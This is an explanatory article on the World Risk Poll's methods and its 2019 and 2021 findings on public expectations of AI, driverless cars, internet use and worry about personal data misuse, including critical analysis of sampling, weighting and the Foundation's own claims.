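# World Risk Poll reports on digital risk, AI and personal data misuse

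## What is the World Risk Poll, and what has it asked about technology?

The World Risk Poll is an international survey of how people perceive and experience risks to their safety. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a London-based charity, funds it, and the polling company Gallup has conducted it every two years since 2019. Most of its questions concern everyday dangers such as unsafe food and water, violent crime and severe weather. Its first two waves, in 2019 and 2021, also asked about artificial intelligence (AI) and harms people may face online. The main publication on these subjects is the Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021: A Digital World* (2022), which draws on 125,911 interviews in 121 countries and territories. Its headline result is that 39% of people expected AI to mostly help people in their country over the next 20 years, while 28% expected it to mostly harm them.

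### The Foundation and Gallup

Lloyd's Register Foundation is a charity that exists to protect life and property at sea, on land and in the air. It owns Lloyd's Register Group, a company whose business grew out of inspecting ships. The Foundation has reason to pay for a world survey because many countries lack good records of who comes to harm and how. Its *About the Poll* traces the first wave to "pressing data gaps on risk and safety" and stresses that the Poll reaches places with little or no official data. At the launch, Gallup described the results as a public good, free for anyone to use. Technology was one hazard among many, which helps explain why the Poll has only ever included a handful of questions on it.

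The World Risk Poll is a block of questions inside the Gallup World Poll, a yearly survey that the American company Gallup has run since 2005 and that covers more than 150 countries. This spares Lloyd's Register Foundation the cost of building a global network of interviewers, but it limits how many questions the Foundation can ask. A World Poll interview takes about an hour in person and half an hour by telephone, according to Gallup, and the Foundation's block had to fit into ten minutes in 2025, according to its *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026). A new topic therefore generally has to replace an old one. For the 2025 wave, the Foundation and Gallup drafted and tested questions on transport habits, then left them out, partly for lack of space.

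Each respondent also answers the World Poll's standard questions on income, education, religion and many other topics, so analysts can compare those answers with the ones on risk.

Gallup completed 154,195 interviews in 2019, 125,911 in 2021, 146,910 in 2023 and 143,459 in 2025. The 2021 total was lower because the Covid-19 pandemic cut the number of countries from 142 to 121, although those 121 still held about 94% of the world's population aged 15 and over. Gallup draws new respondents for every wave, so the Poll can track changes in a country's opinion but not in any one person's.

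### How Gallup chooses respondents

In most countries Gallup interviews about 1,000 people aged 15 or over. The 2021 wave had 3,500 respondents in China, 3,000 in India, 2,001 in Russia, and about 500 each in Iceland and Jamaica. Lloyd's Register Foundation (2022) describes the selection procedure for that wave.

For face-to-face interviews, Gallup first divides the country by region or population size and draws 100 to 125 small areas at random. Where census figures allow, an area's chance of selection is proportional to its population. In each area, a supervisor chooses a starting address. The interviewer stands with their back to the entrance, moves to the right and tries every third household, usually until they have completed eight or ten interviews. At each home, the interviewer lists everyone aged 15 or over, and a computer picks one of them at random. If that person is out, the interviewer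 returns another time. If they refuse, the interviewer moves on to another household and may not interview a relative instead.

For telephone interviews, Gallup dials random numbers or draws from a nationally representative list. In many countries it calls both landlines and mobiles. On a landline, the interviewer asks for the person with the next birthday or picks someone at random from a list of household members. On a mobile, the interviewer normally takes whoever answers, after checking their age. In 2021, interviewers in China, Gabon and the Philippines instead asked for the oldest man or youngest woman, because telephone samples there tended to be unbalanced by age and sex.

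Both routes produce a probability sample, in which people are selected at random with odds the pollster can calculate. This is the Poll's main advantage over cheaper international surveys that rely on volunteers from online panels. The samples are still incomplete. In 2021 Gallup left out insecure or very sparsely settled areas holding about 23% of the population of Mali and 20% of that of Cameroon. Refusals are a larger problem. The median response rate was 86% in the two countries of Southern Africa, where interviewers knocked on doors, and 4% in Northern and Western Europe, where they telephoned. A low response rate makes a result depend heavily on the adjustments made afterwards, though it does not prove that the result is wrong.

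### Weights and margins of error

Gallup weights the answers in two stages. Within each country, it gives more weight to people who had a smaller chance of selection, such as members of large households, and then adjusts the sample to match census figures for sex, age and, where reliable data exist, education or socio-economic status. For regional and world figures, it also applies projection weights, which scale each country's answers to the size of its population aged 15 and over.

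The second stage strongly affects the world figures because China holds roughly a fifth of the world's population in that age range and India nearly as much. A shift of ten points in either country moves the world figure by about two. The effect is visible in *A Digital World*, where 56% of respondents in China expected AI to mostly help and 13% expected it to mostly harm. Gallup could not ask about discrimination in China, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, so Lloyd's Register Foundation leaves those three countries out when it compares people who have and have not experienced discrimination. Among respondents in the remaining countries, optimists and pessimists about AI were about level, at roughly a third each. The worldwide lead of 39% to 28% is therefore due in large part to China. Weighting by population is the right way to find out what the average person thinks, but a poor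 way to find out what is typical of countries.

For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people from a single country, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split (*p* = 0.5). For a sample of 1,000, that widest margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or about 3.1 percentage points either way.

Real samples have a larger margin of error than this. Unequal weights add some error, and clustering adds more in countries where interviews are face to face. People in the same village tend to have similar incomes, schooling and internet access, so interviewing ten of them provides less information than interviewing ten people from across the country. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the ratio of an estimate's variance to what it would be in a simple random sample of the same size. For clustering it equals 1 + (*c*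 − 1) × *ρ*, where *c* is the number of interviews per cluster and *ρ* measures how similar neighbours' answers are. The Foundation's example uses *c* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.1, which gives 1.9. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of 1.9, so it rises from 3.1 points to about 4.3, as if Gallup had interviewed about 530 people instead of 1,000.

The margins of error that the Foundation publishes for each country account for weighting but not for clustering. Kenya's published margin in 2021 was 3.7 points, and with the illustrative clustering effect it would be about 5. No single correction fits every question, because the true value of *ρ* varies between them, but the published margins for face-to-face countries are best treated as too narrow. Comparisons need even more caution, because if two countries, or two waves in one country, each have a margin of 4 points, the difference between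 them has a margin of nearly 6.

### The switch to telephone in 2021

Before the pandemic, Gallup interviewed people face to face in about three-quarters of the countries it surveyed. Gallup (2021) explained that this was unsafe or impossible in most places in 2020, and the company moved almost entirely to telephone interviews. By 2021 it had resumed some in-person interviews, using them in 52 of that wave's 121 countries and the telephone in the other 69.

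Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that 36 of the 119 countries that took part in both waves switched from in-person interviews in 2019 to telephone interviews in 2021. Its country tables show 37. The table in the 2019 methodology (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2019) lists face-to-face interviewing for all 37, and the 2021 table lists telephone interviewing.

| Region | Countries that changed from face to face to telephone |
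|---|---|
| Europe | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Russia, Serbia, Slovakia, Ukraine |
| Asia | China, Malaysia, Myanmar, Philippines, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Thailand, Vietnam |
| Latin America | Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Mexico, Venezuela |
| Middle East and Africa | Algeria, Gabon, Jordan, Lebanon, Morocco, Turkey |

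The discrepancy of one is trivial, but the list includes China, Brazil, Russia and Mexico, which matters because of how the world figures are calculated.

Changing the survey mode can alter results even if opinions stay the same. The Foundation mainly discusses under-coverage, which arises because a telephone survey cannot reach people without telephones. In the countries that switched, ownership was high but not universal. Median response rates also fell between 2019 and 2021, from 47% to 7% in Eastern Europe and from 48% to 15% in Southeastern Asia. The Foundation argues that Gallup's sampling and weighting generally keep the results comparable, and they probably do in part. Weighting can adjust the proportion of older or less educated people in a sample, but it cannot correct for differences in opinion between people who own a telephone and agree to talk and those who do not. People may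 also answer differently by telephone than in person.

Internet use is the technology measure most exposed to this problem, since people without a telephone are unlikely to be online. Lloyd's Register Foundation found that, across the 119 countries surveyed in both years, the share of people who had been online in the previous month rose from 54% in 2019 to 63% in 2021. The change in interview mode could explain some of that increase but probably not all of it, because use also rose by ten percentage points in lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes India, Pakistan, Nigeria and Bangladesh, where Gallup interviewed in person both times.

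In 2023 Gallup returned to face-to-face interviews in virtually all the countries that had used them before the pandemic. The exception was China, where respondents completed a web questionnaire, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2024 Report Methodology* (2024). China was surveyed on the web again in 2025. Both samples came from commercial panels of volunteers, so they are not probability samples. China, which affects the world figure more than any other country, has therefore been surveyed in three different modes over four waves.

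### The technology questions, wave by wave

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025) reprints the questionnaires for all four waves. The table below lists the items on digital technology.

| Wave | AI and automation | Internet use and online harms |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Will AI mostly help or mostly harm people in this country in the next 20 years? (one of three items, with genetically modified food and nuclear power) | Internet use in the past 30 days; worry about online bullying, false information and fraud (yes or no) |
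| 2021 | The same choice about AI, now as a question on its own; would you feel safe in a car without a human driver? | Internet use in the past 30 days; worry about personal information being stolen, used by the government without permission, or used by companies for marketing without permission (very, somewhat or not worried) |
| 2023 | None | None |
| 2025 | None | None |

In both 2019 and 2021, Gallup asked only internet users about online worries. The two sets of questions cannot show a trend because they cover different hazards, apart from some overlap between fraud and stolen information. The answer options also differ, since a yes in 2019 could mean anything from mild unease to real fear. Only the AI question and the question on internet use allow a comparison over time, and the AI question's wording and setting changed between the waves, which may have affected the answers.

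In all four waves, Gallup has also asked an open question, with no list of answers to choose from, about what people see as the biggest risk to their everyday safety. It sorts the replies into categories, one of which is internet or technology-related risks. This category counts only people who rank technology above risks such as crime, illness, traffic and money troubles, so it does not measure how many people worry about technology to a lesser degree. It also does not separate AI from other technology-related risks.

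As far as the published record shows, the Poll last measured opinion on AI in 2021, before chatbots came into wide use. The Foundation's question list is inconsistent about this. Its 2019 section labels the AI question as repeated in 2021 and 2023, but the 2023 section has no AI question, and the 2021 section has no such label. The question on internet use has a similar stray reference to 2023. *About the Poll* lists severe weather and climate resilience, workplace safety and waste management as subjects of the 2023 reports, and places AI and data misuse among the topics of "previous Polls". The reference to 2023 in the AI question's label is therefore very probably a mistake, though the individual answers from that year would settle the matter. *The World Risk Poll*, the Foundation's announcement of the 2025 questions by Gardner, Vaughan and Hey, lists additions on climate, weather and disaster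 warnings but none on AI or data.

### Where the results appear

Lloyd's Register Foundation and Gallup published the full results and analysis of the 2019 poll in a single report in 2020. They split the 2021 results across four themed reports, and *A Digital World* is the one on technology. It gives the answers on AI mostly by region, but its web page adds a chart that ranks every country by those answers.

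A set of country sheets accompanies the report. The sheet for Denmark, from Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* series, compares the answers of 1,000 Danes with the world figures on AI, self-driving cars, internet use and the three misuses of personal data, and breaks some of the results down by sex and income. The sheets are useful for looking up one country, but they omit the margins of error, which are in the methodology.

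The individual answers are also free to download and use with attribution, according to Princeton University's *World Risk Poll* catalogue entry. The files include both kinds of weight, so a researcher can recalculate a world figure without China, weight every country equally, or drop the countries that switched to telephone interviews.

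## Do people expect AI to help or harm their country?

In 2021, Gallup found that 39% of people worldwide said AI would mostly help people in their country over the next 20 years, while 28% said it would mostly harm them. Another 22% had no opinion, 8% did not know or would not answer, and 2% said it would do neither. Among those who chose help or harm, about 58% chose help.

The world figures had barely changed in two years. In the 2019 wave, 41% of people across all 142 countries expected AI to help their country and 30% expected it to cause harm (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2019). In countries surveyed in both waves, the share expecting help went from 40% to 39%, and the share expecting harm went from 30% to 28%.

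In 2021, 42% of men and 35% of women expected AI to help their country. The gap was 17 points in Denmark (63% to 46%). In 2019, expectations also differed by age, mainly among women. Among women, 42% of those under 30 expected AI to help, compared with 28% of those aged 65 and over. Among men, the figures were 47% and 40%.

### What respondents had in mind

In 2021, interviewers described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own", then asked whether it would mostly help or mostly harm people "in this country" in the next 20 years. That description fits a robot in a film better than most of the AI in use in 2021. Lloyd's Register Foundation's examples of AI include voice assistants, medical diagnosis and climate models, which few people would call robots. The Foundation accepts that the definition could be interpreted in many ways. In 2019, interviewers were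 instructed to tell anyone who asked what a term meant to go by their own understanding.

Other research from the period suggests that those understandings differed between countries. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Moessner and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and found that how common the four reactions in its title were varied by country. People in different countries may therefore answer the Poll differently because they picture different things. The question did not mention any particular use, so the answers are best read as a general feeling about intelligent machines.

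The question ended by inviting people without an opinion to "just say so". This discourages guessing, which is useful where many respondents have barely heard of AI, but it makes the results hard to compare with polls that press for an answer. The previous question, on driverless cars, had no such invitation, and only 8% of people did not choose a side, compared with about 30% on AI. American polls also vary in how many people take no side. In a survey described in *General attitudes toward AI*, 28% of Americans neither supported nor opposed developing AI and 10% did not know. In another poll cited there, everyone took a side, with 77% having positive expectations and 23% negative ones.

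The "no opinion" answers also affect country rankings. Lloyd's Register Foundation ranks the most optimistic countries by subtracting the percentage of people who expect harm from the percentage who expect help, which puts Germany (59% help, 20% harm) above Iceland (48% help, 14% harm). But among people who expected either help or harm, 77% of Icelanders expected help, compared with 75% of Germans. More than a third of Icelanders had no view, compared with 11% of Germans.

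### Regions and countries

National results varied widely around the world average. In South Korea, 70% of people expected help and 15% expected harm, while in the United States the figures were 32% and 34%. Eastern Africa was the only region where a majority expected harm. The share was 62% in Tanzania and 57% in both Kenya and Uganda.

The Foundation's 2021 report compares the two waves only at world level. *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020) gives regional figures calculated from the 2019 data. Comparing them with the 2021 results shows how much regional opinion changed while the world total stayed stable.

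| Region | 2019: help / harm (%) | 2021: help / harm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 59 / 11 | 57 / 13 |
| Southeastern Asia | 37 / 25 | 33 / 27 |
| Central Asia | 36 / 34 | 33 / 28 |
| Middle East | 38 / 33 | 32 / 32 |
| Southern Asia | 31 / 33 | 31 / 36 |
| Northern America | 41 / 47 | 33 / 34 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 26 / 49 | 30 / 34 |
| Europe | 38 / 43 | Northern/Western 48 / 27; Southern 44 / 35; Eastern 38 / 27 |
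| Africa | 41 / 31 | Central/Western 30 / 37; Southern 24 / 37; Northern 23 / 33; Eastern 22 / 51 |

Opinion in Europe went from leaning towards harm to leaning towards help, while opinion in Africa moved the other way. The main regional message of *A Digital World* is that people in low-income regions are the most wary of AI, but there was no sign of this in 2019, when 45% of people in low-income economies expected AI to help their country, compared with 44% in high-income ones.

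Opinion may have shifted, but changes this large and in opposite directions are unusual over two years, and changes in the survey could also explain them. The set of countries changed, and Ethiopia, one of Africa's most populous, took part only in 2019. The switch to telephone interviews may have affected results in Latin America and parts of Europe, but it cannot explain much in sub-Saharan Africa, where only Gabon switched.

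Changes to the questionnaire may explain some of the shift. In 2019 AI came last in a list, after genetically modified food and nuclear power. In high-income economies, 57% of people expected genetically modified food to cause harm, and opinion on nuclear power was divided. People in low-income economies were much more favourable, especially to nuclear power, which 52% expected to help and 21% to harm. Answers to one question often influence answers to the next, so the list could have made Europeans gloomier about AI and Africans more hopeful. The 2021 poll dropped the list, and views of AI became more positive in Europe and more negative in Africa, as this explanation would predict. The invitation to have no opinion was also moved from the start of the list to the end of the AI question. That may be why the share of people in Northern America who chose neither help nor harm rose from 12%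 to about a third. These explanations are unproven, and settling the matter would take an experiment with both versions of the question.

Eastern Asia's optimism is the regional result that deserves most confidence, because it appears in both waves. The pessimism of poorer countries is less certain. The World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022) reports the opposite pattern in a survey that Ipsos carried out in late 2021. Ipsos interviewed 19,504 adults in only 28 countries and asked about products and services that use AI, so the two surveys do not directly contradict each other, but they show that the answer depends on which poor countries a pollster includes and what it asks about.

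The Foundation's summary counts Central and Southeastern Asia among the optimistic regions and Southern Asia among the pessimistic ones, while its chapter on AI describes all three as about evenly divided. Both use the same figures, but the summary counts any lead, however small, and the chapter treats gaps of up to six points as ties. Roupakia, in *Artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia*, describes the region as cautious, citing the finding that only 36% of men and 30% of women expected AI to help. Those shares are below the world average but close to those in the rest of the world when China is excluded.

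Some of the publicity claims more than the data support. The press release, Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence*, refers to "clear majorities" expecting harm in low-income regions, but only Eastern Africa had a majority, at 51%. A web article, Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Eastern Africa is not ready to accept artificial intelligence*, treats the same result as a sign of unreadiness, but Gallup did not ask whether people would accept or use AI. People who expect AI to do harm can still be ready to use it, and they can have good reasons for expecting harm.

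### Does living with technology make people optimistic?

Views of AI are more positive in places that lead in developing it, and Lloyd's Register Foundation suggests that familiarity "may play a role" in this confidence. The ten countries where expectations of help most exceeded expectations of harm were, in order, South Korea, Japan, Finland, Sweden, China, Germany, Norway, Estonia, Denmark and Iceland. The economic argument behind this is that countries that build a technology share in the wealth it creates, while late adopters only buy it and mostly notice the disruption.

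The list only partly supports this argument. South Korea, Japan, China and Germany were among the ten countries with the most private investment in AI between 2013 and 2021, but Estonia and Iceland are not major AI powers. The United States, which led the world in investment along with China, was evenly split. Most of the ten countries on the list are also rich, well connected and not very religious, and comparing national averages cannot separate these traits. In 2019 the Foundation highlighted another trait, trust in scientists. People were more likely to expect harm from AI in countries where that trust was low.

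Worry about jobs may partly explain the economic differences in these views. Neudert and colleagues found that 47% of executives and officials expected AI to help in 2019, and 36% expected harm. Among construction and manufacturing workers, 35% expected help and 42% expected harm, and service workers gave nearly the same answers. But 38% of farm workers expected help and only 28% expected harm, so views did not split simply between white-collar and manual workers. About a third of farm workers took no side.

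Lloyd's Register Foundation also describes a link between "exposure and trust" among individuals. Worldwide, 44% of people with internet access expected AI to help, compared with 28% of those without. However, the comparison pools people from every country, so it partly reflects where internet users live. In Eastern Asia, 73% of people had been online in the past month and 57% expected AI to help. In Southern Asia, both figures were 31%. If the two regions had equal populations, and people online and offline within each region held the same views, pooling them would still show 49% of people online and 38% of people offline expecting AI to help. Geography alone would produce that 11-point gap, compared with the 16-point gap the Foundation reports.

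The Foundation also looked at education. Among people with primary schooling or less, 34% expected AI to help, rising to 43% among those with internet access. This does not remove the problem, because 55% of people in Eastern Asia have no more than primary schooling, and they make up many of the world's less educated internet users. Comparing people with and without internet access within each country would be a better test, and the published data allow it. But internet access would still be a poor measure of contact with AI, and Gallup did not ask respondents whether they had used AI.

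### Religion and the American exception

Religious people were less optimistic. Of those who called religion important in their daily lives, 32% expected AI to help and 34% expected harm, compared with 48% and 21% of everyone else. Among people with both internet access and post-secondary education, 47% of the religious group expected AI to help, still below the 64% of everyone else. These figures are again pooled, and only 17% of people in Eastern Asia said religion was important to them, so the non-religious group includes many Chinese respondents.

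That difficulty doesn't affect the American figures, which all come from one country. *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*, from Lloyd's Register Foundation, reports that 25% of religious Americans expected AI to help, compared with 43% of other Americans. The Foundation says religion "may factor into" the country's lack of enthusiasm, since 58% of Americans are religious by this measure, compared with 31% of people in Northern/Western Europe.

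Its figures allow an estimate of how much religion could account for. If *r* is the religious share of the population, the share expecting help is *r* × 25% + (1 − *r*) × 43%. With *r* at 58%, this gives about 33%, close to the published 32%. With *r* at the European level of 31%, it gives about 37%, but the actual figure in Northern/Western Europe was 48%. Making Americans as secular as Europeans would close roughly five points of a 15-point gap, or about a third, so most of the difference must have some other source. Even Americans for whom religion was unimportant were less optimistic, at 43%, than the average person in Northern/Western Europe.

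A third is also a generous estimate, because it assumes that religion explains the whole gap between religious and other Americans, when age, politics, schooling and region could explain some of it. The Foundation suggests that many believers are uneasy about AI for theological reasons, as they have been about genetically modified food and stem cell research, but no question in the Poll tested this.

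AI could also influence religion. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* reports an experiment in which 1,400 people read about advances in either AI or other sciences. Reading about AI weakened religious conviction more. If contact with AI can make people both less religious and more comfortable with the technology, the two would go together even if religious people had no theological objection to AI. But the experiment measured a temporary effect, and it would be a stretch to use it to explain an 18-point gap among Americans.

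### Discrimination

Worldwide, people who had experienced discrimination over their skin colour, ethnic group or sex were only slightly more pessimistic about AI than others, although critics have often warned that AI can copy human prejudice when it helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Among those who had experienced such discrimination, 35% expected AI to help and 35% expected harm, compared with 33% and 32% among those who had not. The clearest difference was that people who had experienced discrimination were less likely to have no view (27% against 32%).

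Both groups appear less optimistic than the world as a whole because this analysis leaves out China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The gap between the 35% and the worldwide 39% is therefore not evidence that discrimination lowered optimism.

In 16 countries, however, the share expecting harm was at least ten percentage points higher among people who had faced discrimination. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People who have experienced discrimination have stronger views on AI* highlights three Scandinavian countries where opinion of AI was otherwise very favourable.

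| Country | Expected harm, no discrimination (%) | Expected harm, discrimination (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 14 | 26 |
| Denmark | 15 | 26 |
| Sweden | 11 | 21 |

In all three, discrimination over race, nationality or skin colour contributed more to the gap than discrimination over sex. Even so, people there who had faced discrimination were no more likely to expect harm than the average person worldwide.

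These comparisons rest on small groups. Almost a quarter of people worldwide report having experienced discrimination, according to the OECD (2025), which used the Poll's data. In a sample of 1,000, that would mean comparing about 250 people with 750. For Norway, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly six points, before accounting for weighting. The Scandinavian gaps are larger than that, but the Foundation looked at 118 countries, and comparing that many will produce some big gaps by chance, especially where few people report discrimination. The Foundation's list of 16 countries also omits Armenia and Uzbekistan, although a map on the same web page puts both among the five countries with the largest gaps, at 14 to 17 points.

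The Foundation suggests that publicity about biased algorithms may have raised concern in Scandinavia. Its example is a 2019 complaint by David Hansson, a Danish software developer, that his Apple credit card gave him 20 times his wife's limit. Regulators later cleared Apple and its banking partner, Goldman Sachs, of wrongdoing. This explanation is plausible for Denmark but less so for Afghanistan, Nicaragua and Morocco, which are also among the 16 countries. A simpler possibility is that people who have been treated unfairly expect less good from powerful institutions, whatever technology those institutions use. The Poll had no question about what kind of harm people feared, so its data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

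### Self-driving cars

Interviewers also asked a more concrete question, which was whether people would feel safe being driven in a driverless car if cars could drive themselves "in the next few years". Worldwide, 27% said yes and 65% said no. In every country, more people said they would not feel safe than said they would. Denmark had the highest share who would feel safe, at 45%, but 54% there said they would not.

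Only two of the ten countries most at ease with driverless cars, Denmark and Sweden, are also among the ten most optimistic about AI. Denmark had the highest share of people who would feel safe in a driverless car, followed by the United Arab Emirates and Afghanistan (44% each), Italy (43%), Spain and Kyrgyzstan (41% each), Sweden (40%), Saudi Arabia (39%), and Iran and Nepal (38% each). South Korea, Japan, China and Germany are not in this top ten, which weighs against the idea that leading in AI makes a population comfortable with it. In Afghanistan, 54% of men but only 34% of women would feel safe. Lloyd's Register Foundation links this gap to social norms that deter women from driving alone, although the question was about being a passenger.

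Among people with post-secondary education, 35% would feel safe in the car, compared with 28% of those with secondary education and 25% of those with primary education or less, but internet access made a larger difference than education.

| Education | Would feel safe, with internet access (%) | Would feel safe, without internet access (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary or less | 31 | 21 |
| Secondary | 30 | 20 |
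| Post-secondary | 35 | 26 |

Among people with internet access, those with secondary schooling were no more confident than those with primary schooling. The Foundation concludes that being online may help people grow comfortable with new technology. That is possible, but these figures also pool every country, so they cannot separate the effect of being online from that of living in a country where most people are online.

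## How worried are people about their data and about other online harms?

In 2021, 77% of internet users worldwide worried that someone would steal their personal information, 74% that companies would use it for marketing without their permission, and 68% that the government would use it without their permission. Gallup put these questions only to people who had been online in the past 30 days, who made up 63% of the world's population aged 15 and over, up from 54% in 2019.

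### Who was online

The poll asked only people who had been online about their personal data, so most people in low-income countries were not asked. Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that 22% of people in low-income countries had been online, compared with 41% in lower-middle-income, 76% in upper-middle-income and 89% in high-income countries. If Gallup interviewed 1,000 people in a country and 22% were online, the results on personal data rest on about 220 answers. The margin of error is then at least 6.6 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the full sample.

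The gap in internet use between men and women was widest in Southern Asia, where 42% of men and 19% of women were internet users, compared with 74% and 72% in the rest of the world. Differences in schooling explain only part of the gap. Among Southern Asians with secondary education, 61% of men and 43% of women were internet users, and among those with primary education or less, 25% of men and 10% of women were. If Southern Asia has equal numbers of men and women, about 69% of its internet users are men, so its figures on worry about data mainly reflect men's views.

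Internet use rose fastest among people aged 65 and over, from 28% in 2019 to 46% in 2021. The Foundation suggests that the pandemic pushed many of them online. The switch to telephone interviews may also have contributed, since the biggest increases among older people came in Eastern Europe, Southeastern Asia, Eastern Asia and Latin America, where most of the countries that switched are located.

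### Theft, companies and governments

The table below gives the worldwide answers on the three possible misuses, which interviewers read out in random order.

| What could happen to personal information | Very worried (%) | Somewhat worried (%) | Not worried (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 44 | 33 | 22 |
| Use by companies for marketing without permission | 41 | 34 | 24 |
| Use by the government without permission | 37 | 31 | 31 |

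The Foundation's summary gives the total for companies as 74% and its chapter on data gives 75%. Rounding probably explains the difference.

The regional figures below come from the same report. The two columns on companies and governments count only people who were very worried.

| Region | Theft: very worried (%) | Theft: very or somewhat worried (%) | Companies (%) | Government (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
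| Central/Western Africa | 62 | 82 | 56 | 55 |
| Southeastern Asia | 61 | 86 | 56 | 52 |
| Southern Africa | 60 | 77 | 56 | 51 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 56 | 85 | 47 | 45 |
| Eastern Africa | 54 | 76 | 48 | 47 |
| Southern Europe | 43 | 78 | 41 | 36 |
| Southern Asia | 42 | 68 | 35 | 36 |
| Eastern Asia | 41 | 88 | 33 | 29 |
| Northern America | 40 | 85 | 43 | 33 |
| Middle East | 38 | 66 | 43 | 31 |
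| Northern Africa | 33 | 63 | 28 | 31 |
| Eastern Europe | 32 | 71 | 29 | 29 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 24 | 81 | 31 | 19 |
| Northern/Western Europe | 23 | 73 | 29 | 17 |
| Central Asia | 16 | 41 | 15 | 16 |

The Foundation emphasises the "very worried" answers, which put sub-Saharan Africa, Southeastern Asia and Latin America at the top. Adding people who were somewhat worried moves Eastern Asia from eighth place to first and puts Australia and New Zealand above Eastern and Southern Africa. Worry about theft was therefore common almost everywhere, but the poorer regions stood out for how many people chose the strongest answer. Some of that difference may arise because people in some cultures choose the ends of a scale more readily than people in others.

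By the broader measure, the most worried countries were the Philippines (93%), Indonesia (92%), and South Korea, Brazil and Gabon (91% each), according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Globally, more than three quarters of people worry about their personal data*. The least worried were Tajikistan (34%), Uzbekistan (35%), Kyrgyzstan (38%), Armenia (41%) and Jordan (48%). South Korea was also the country most optimistic about AI, despite its high level of worry about data.

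In four regions, clearly more people were very worried about companies than about the government. The gap was 12 percentage points in Northern/Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand, and the Middle East, and 10 points in Northern America. Elsewhere it was five points or less, and in Northern Africa slightly more people were very worried about the government.

### Who worries most

People short of money were much more likely to be very worried about their data. Among internet users living comfortably on their income, 35% were very worried about theft, compared with 44% of those getting by, 48% of those finding it difficult and 56% of those finding it very difficult. Across the same groups, the share very worried about government use rose from 28% to 48%, and the share very worried about use by companies from 34% to 52%. The Foundation points out that identity theft does more damage to people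 who would struggle if they lost access to credit, benefits or utilities, and that sellers of payday loans and other predatory services target the poor in some countries.

Both explanations are reasonable, but these figures, like those on AI, combine all countries. A larger share of people live comfortably in rich countries, and in most rich regions a smaller share of internet users were very worried. Part of the 21-point gap on theft therefore probably reflects where people live.

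Discrimination showed a similar pattern. The comparison covers discrimination over skin colour, ethnicity, sex, religion or disability.

| Very worried about | No discrimination (%) | One kind (%) | Two or more kinds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 42 | 46 | 54 |
| Use by companies | 38 | 45 | 52 |
| Use by the government | 34 | 38 | 48 |

Among people who had faced discrimination and were finding it very difficult to live on their income, 64% were very worried about data theft. Worldwide, discrimination was only weakly linked to pessimism about AI, so it is a better guide to worry about data. However, these figures are also pooled.

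Worry about theft fell with age. Among people under 50, 46% were very worried, compared with 40% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those aged 65 and over. Differences by sex and education were small. Among women, 46% were very worried, compared with 42% of men. The figure was 47% for people with primary education or less and 40% for those with post-secondary education.

### Rule of law and confidence in government

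The Foundation found that the share of internet users who were very worried about theft tended to be higher in countries with lower scores on the World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index, which measures how far countries adhere to the rule of law in practice. It argues that these countries are less able to enforce privacy rights and to restrain officials who want to misuse data.

The Foundation plots the countries on a chart but gives no correlation coefficient, so readers cannot tell how strong the link between weak rule of law and worry is. The coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two sets of figures follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear link) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Even a strong link would not show that weak rule of law causes worry, because countries with weak rule of law also tend to be poorer and have younger internet users, and both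 traits go with more worry in the Poll. A fair test would compare countries with similar incomes and similarly aged internet users.

A comparison of countries also cannot show how individuals think. Worry could be high in countries with weak courts even if people there who distrust the courts worry no more than those who trust them. *A Cross-National Multilevel Analysis of Fear of Crime* used answers from 47,996 people in 36 countries and separated differences between countries from differences within them. Confidence in government was linked to fear of crime mainly between countries, whereas people's views of how well their government performed were linked to fear both between and within countries.

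In the World Risk Poll, 43% of internet users worldwide who lacked confidence in their national government were very worried that it would use their data without permission, compared with 31% of those who had confidence. The gap was much wider in some places, including Hong Kong (52% to 10%), the United States (46% to 17%) and Japan (36% to 12%). Differences in national wealth or law cannot explain these three gaps, because each comparison is between people in the same place.

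### Does worry mean distrust?

The Lloyd's Register Foundation press release *The great data debate* said that a majority of "world citizens" do not trust their governments with their personal information, based on the 68% of internet users who were worried about government use of it. But internet users were only 63% of the population, so about 43% of people aged 15 and over were online and worried, and about 23% were online and very worried. The views of people who were not online are unknown.

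The press release also omits "without permission" from its opening sentence, which changes the meaning. Many people accept that a tax office or hospital holds their data but would object to uses they had not agreed to. In a recent Australian survey, 92% said data collection could be acceptable under conditions such as a clear purpose and consent, according to Digital Watch's *Australian privacy concerns rise as trust in AI companies falls*.

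Worry can also have causes other than distrust. Of people who had confidence in their government, 31% were very worried about what it might do with their data. In Mauritius the figure was 44%, higher than the 32% among Iranians who had no confidence in their government, although some Iranians may have been reluctant to criticise it over the telephone. Worry can also lead people to want more government involvement. In a poll described in *Americans have little trust in online security* (O'Brien, 2021), 64% of Americans thought their social media activity was not secure. Most were dissatisfied with the federal government's efforts to protect their data, but nearly three-quarters wanted national standards for how companies handle it.

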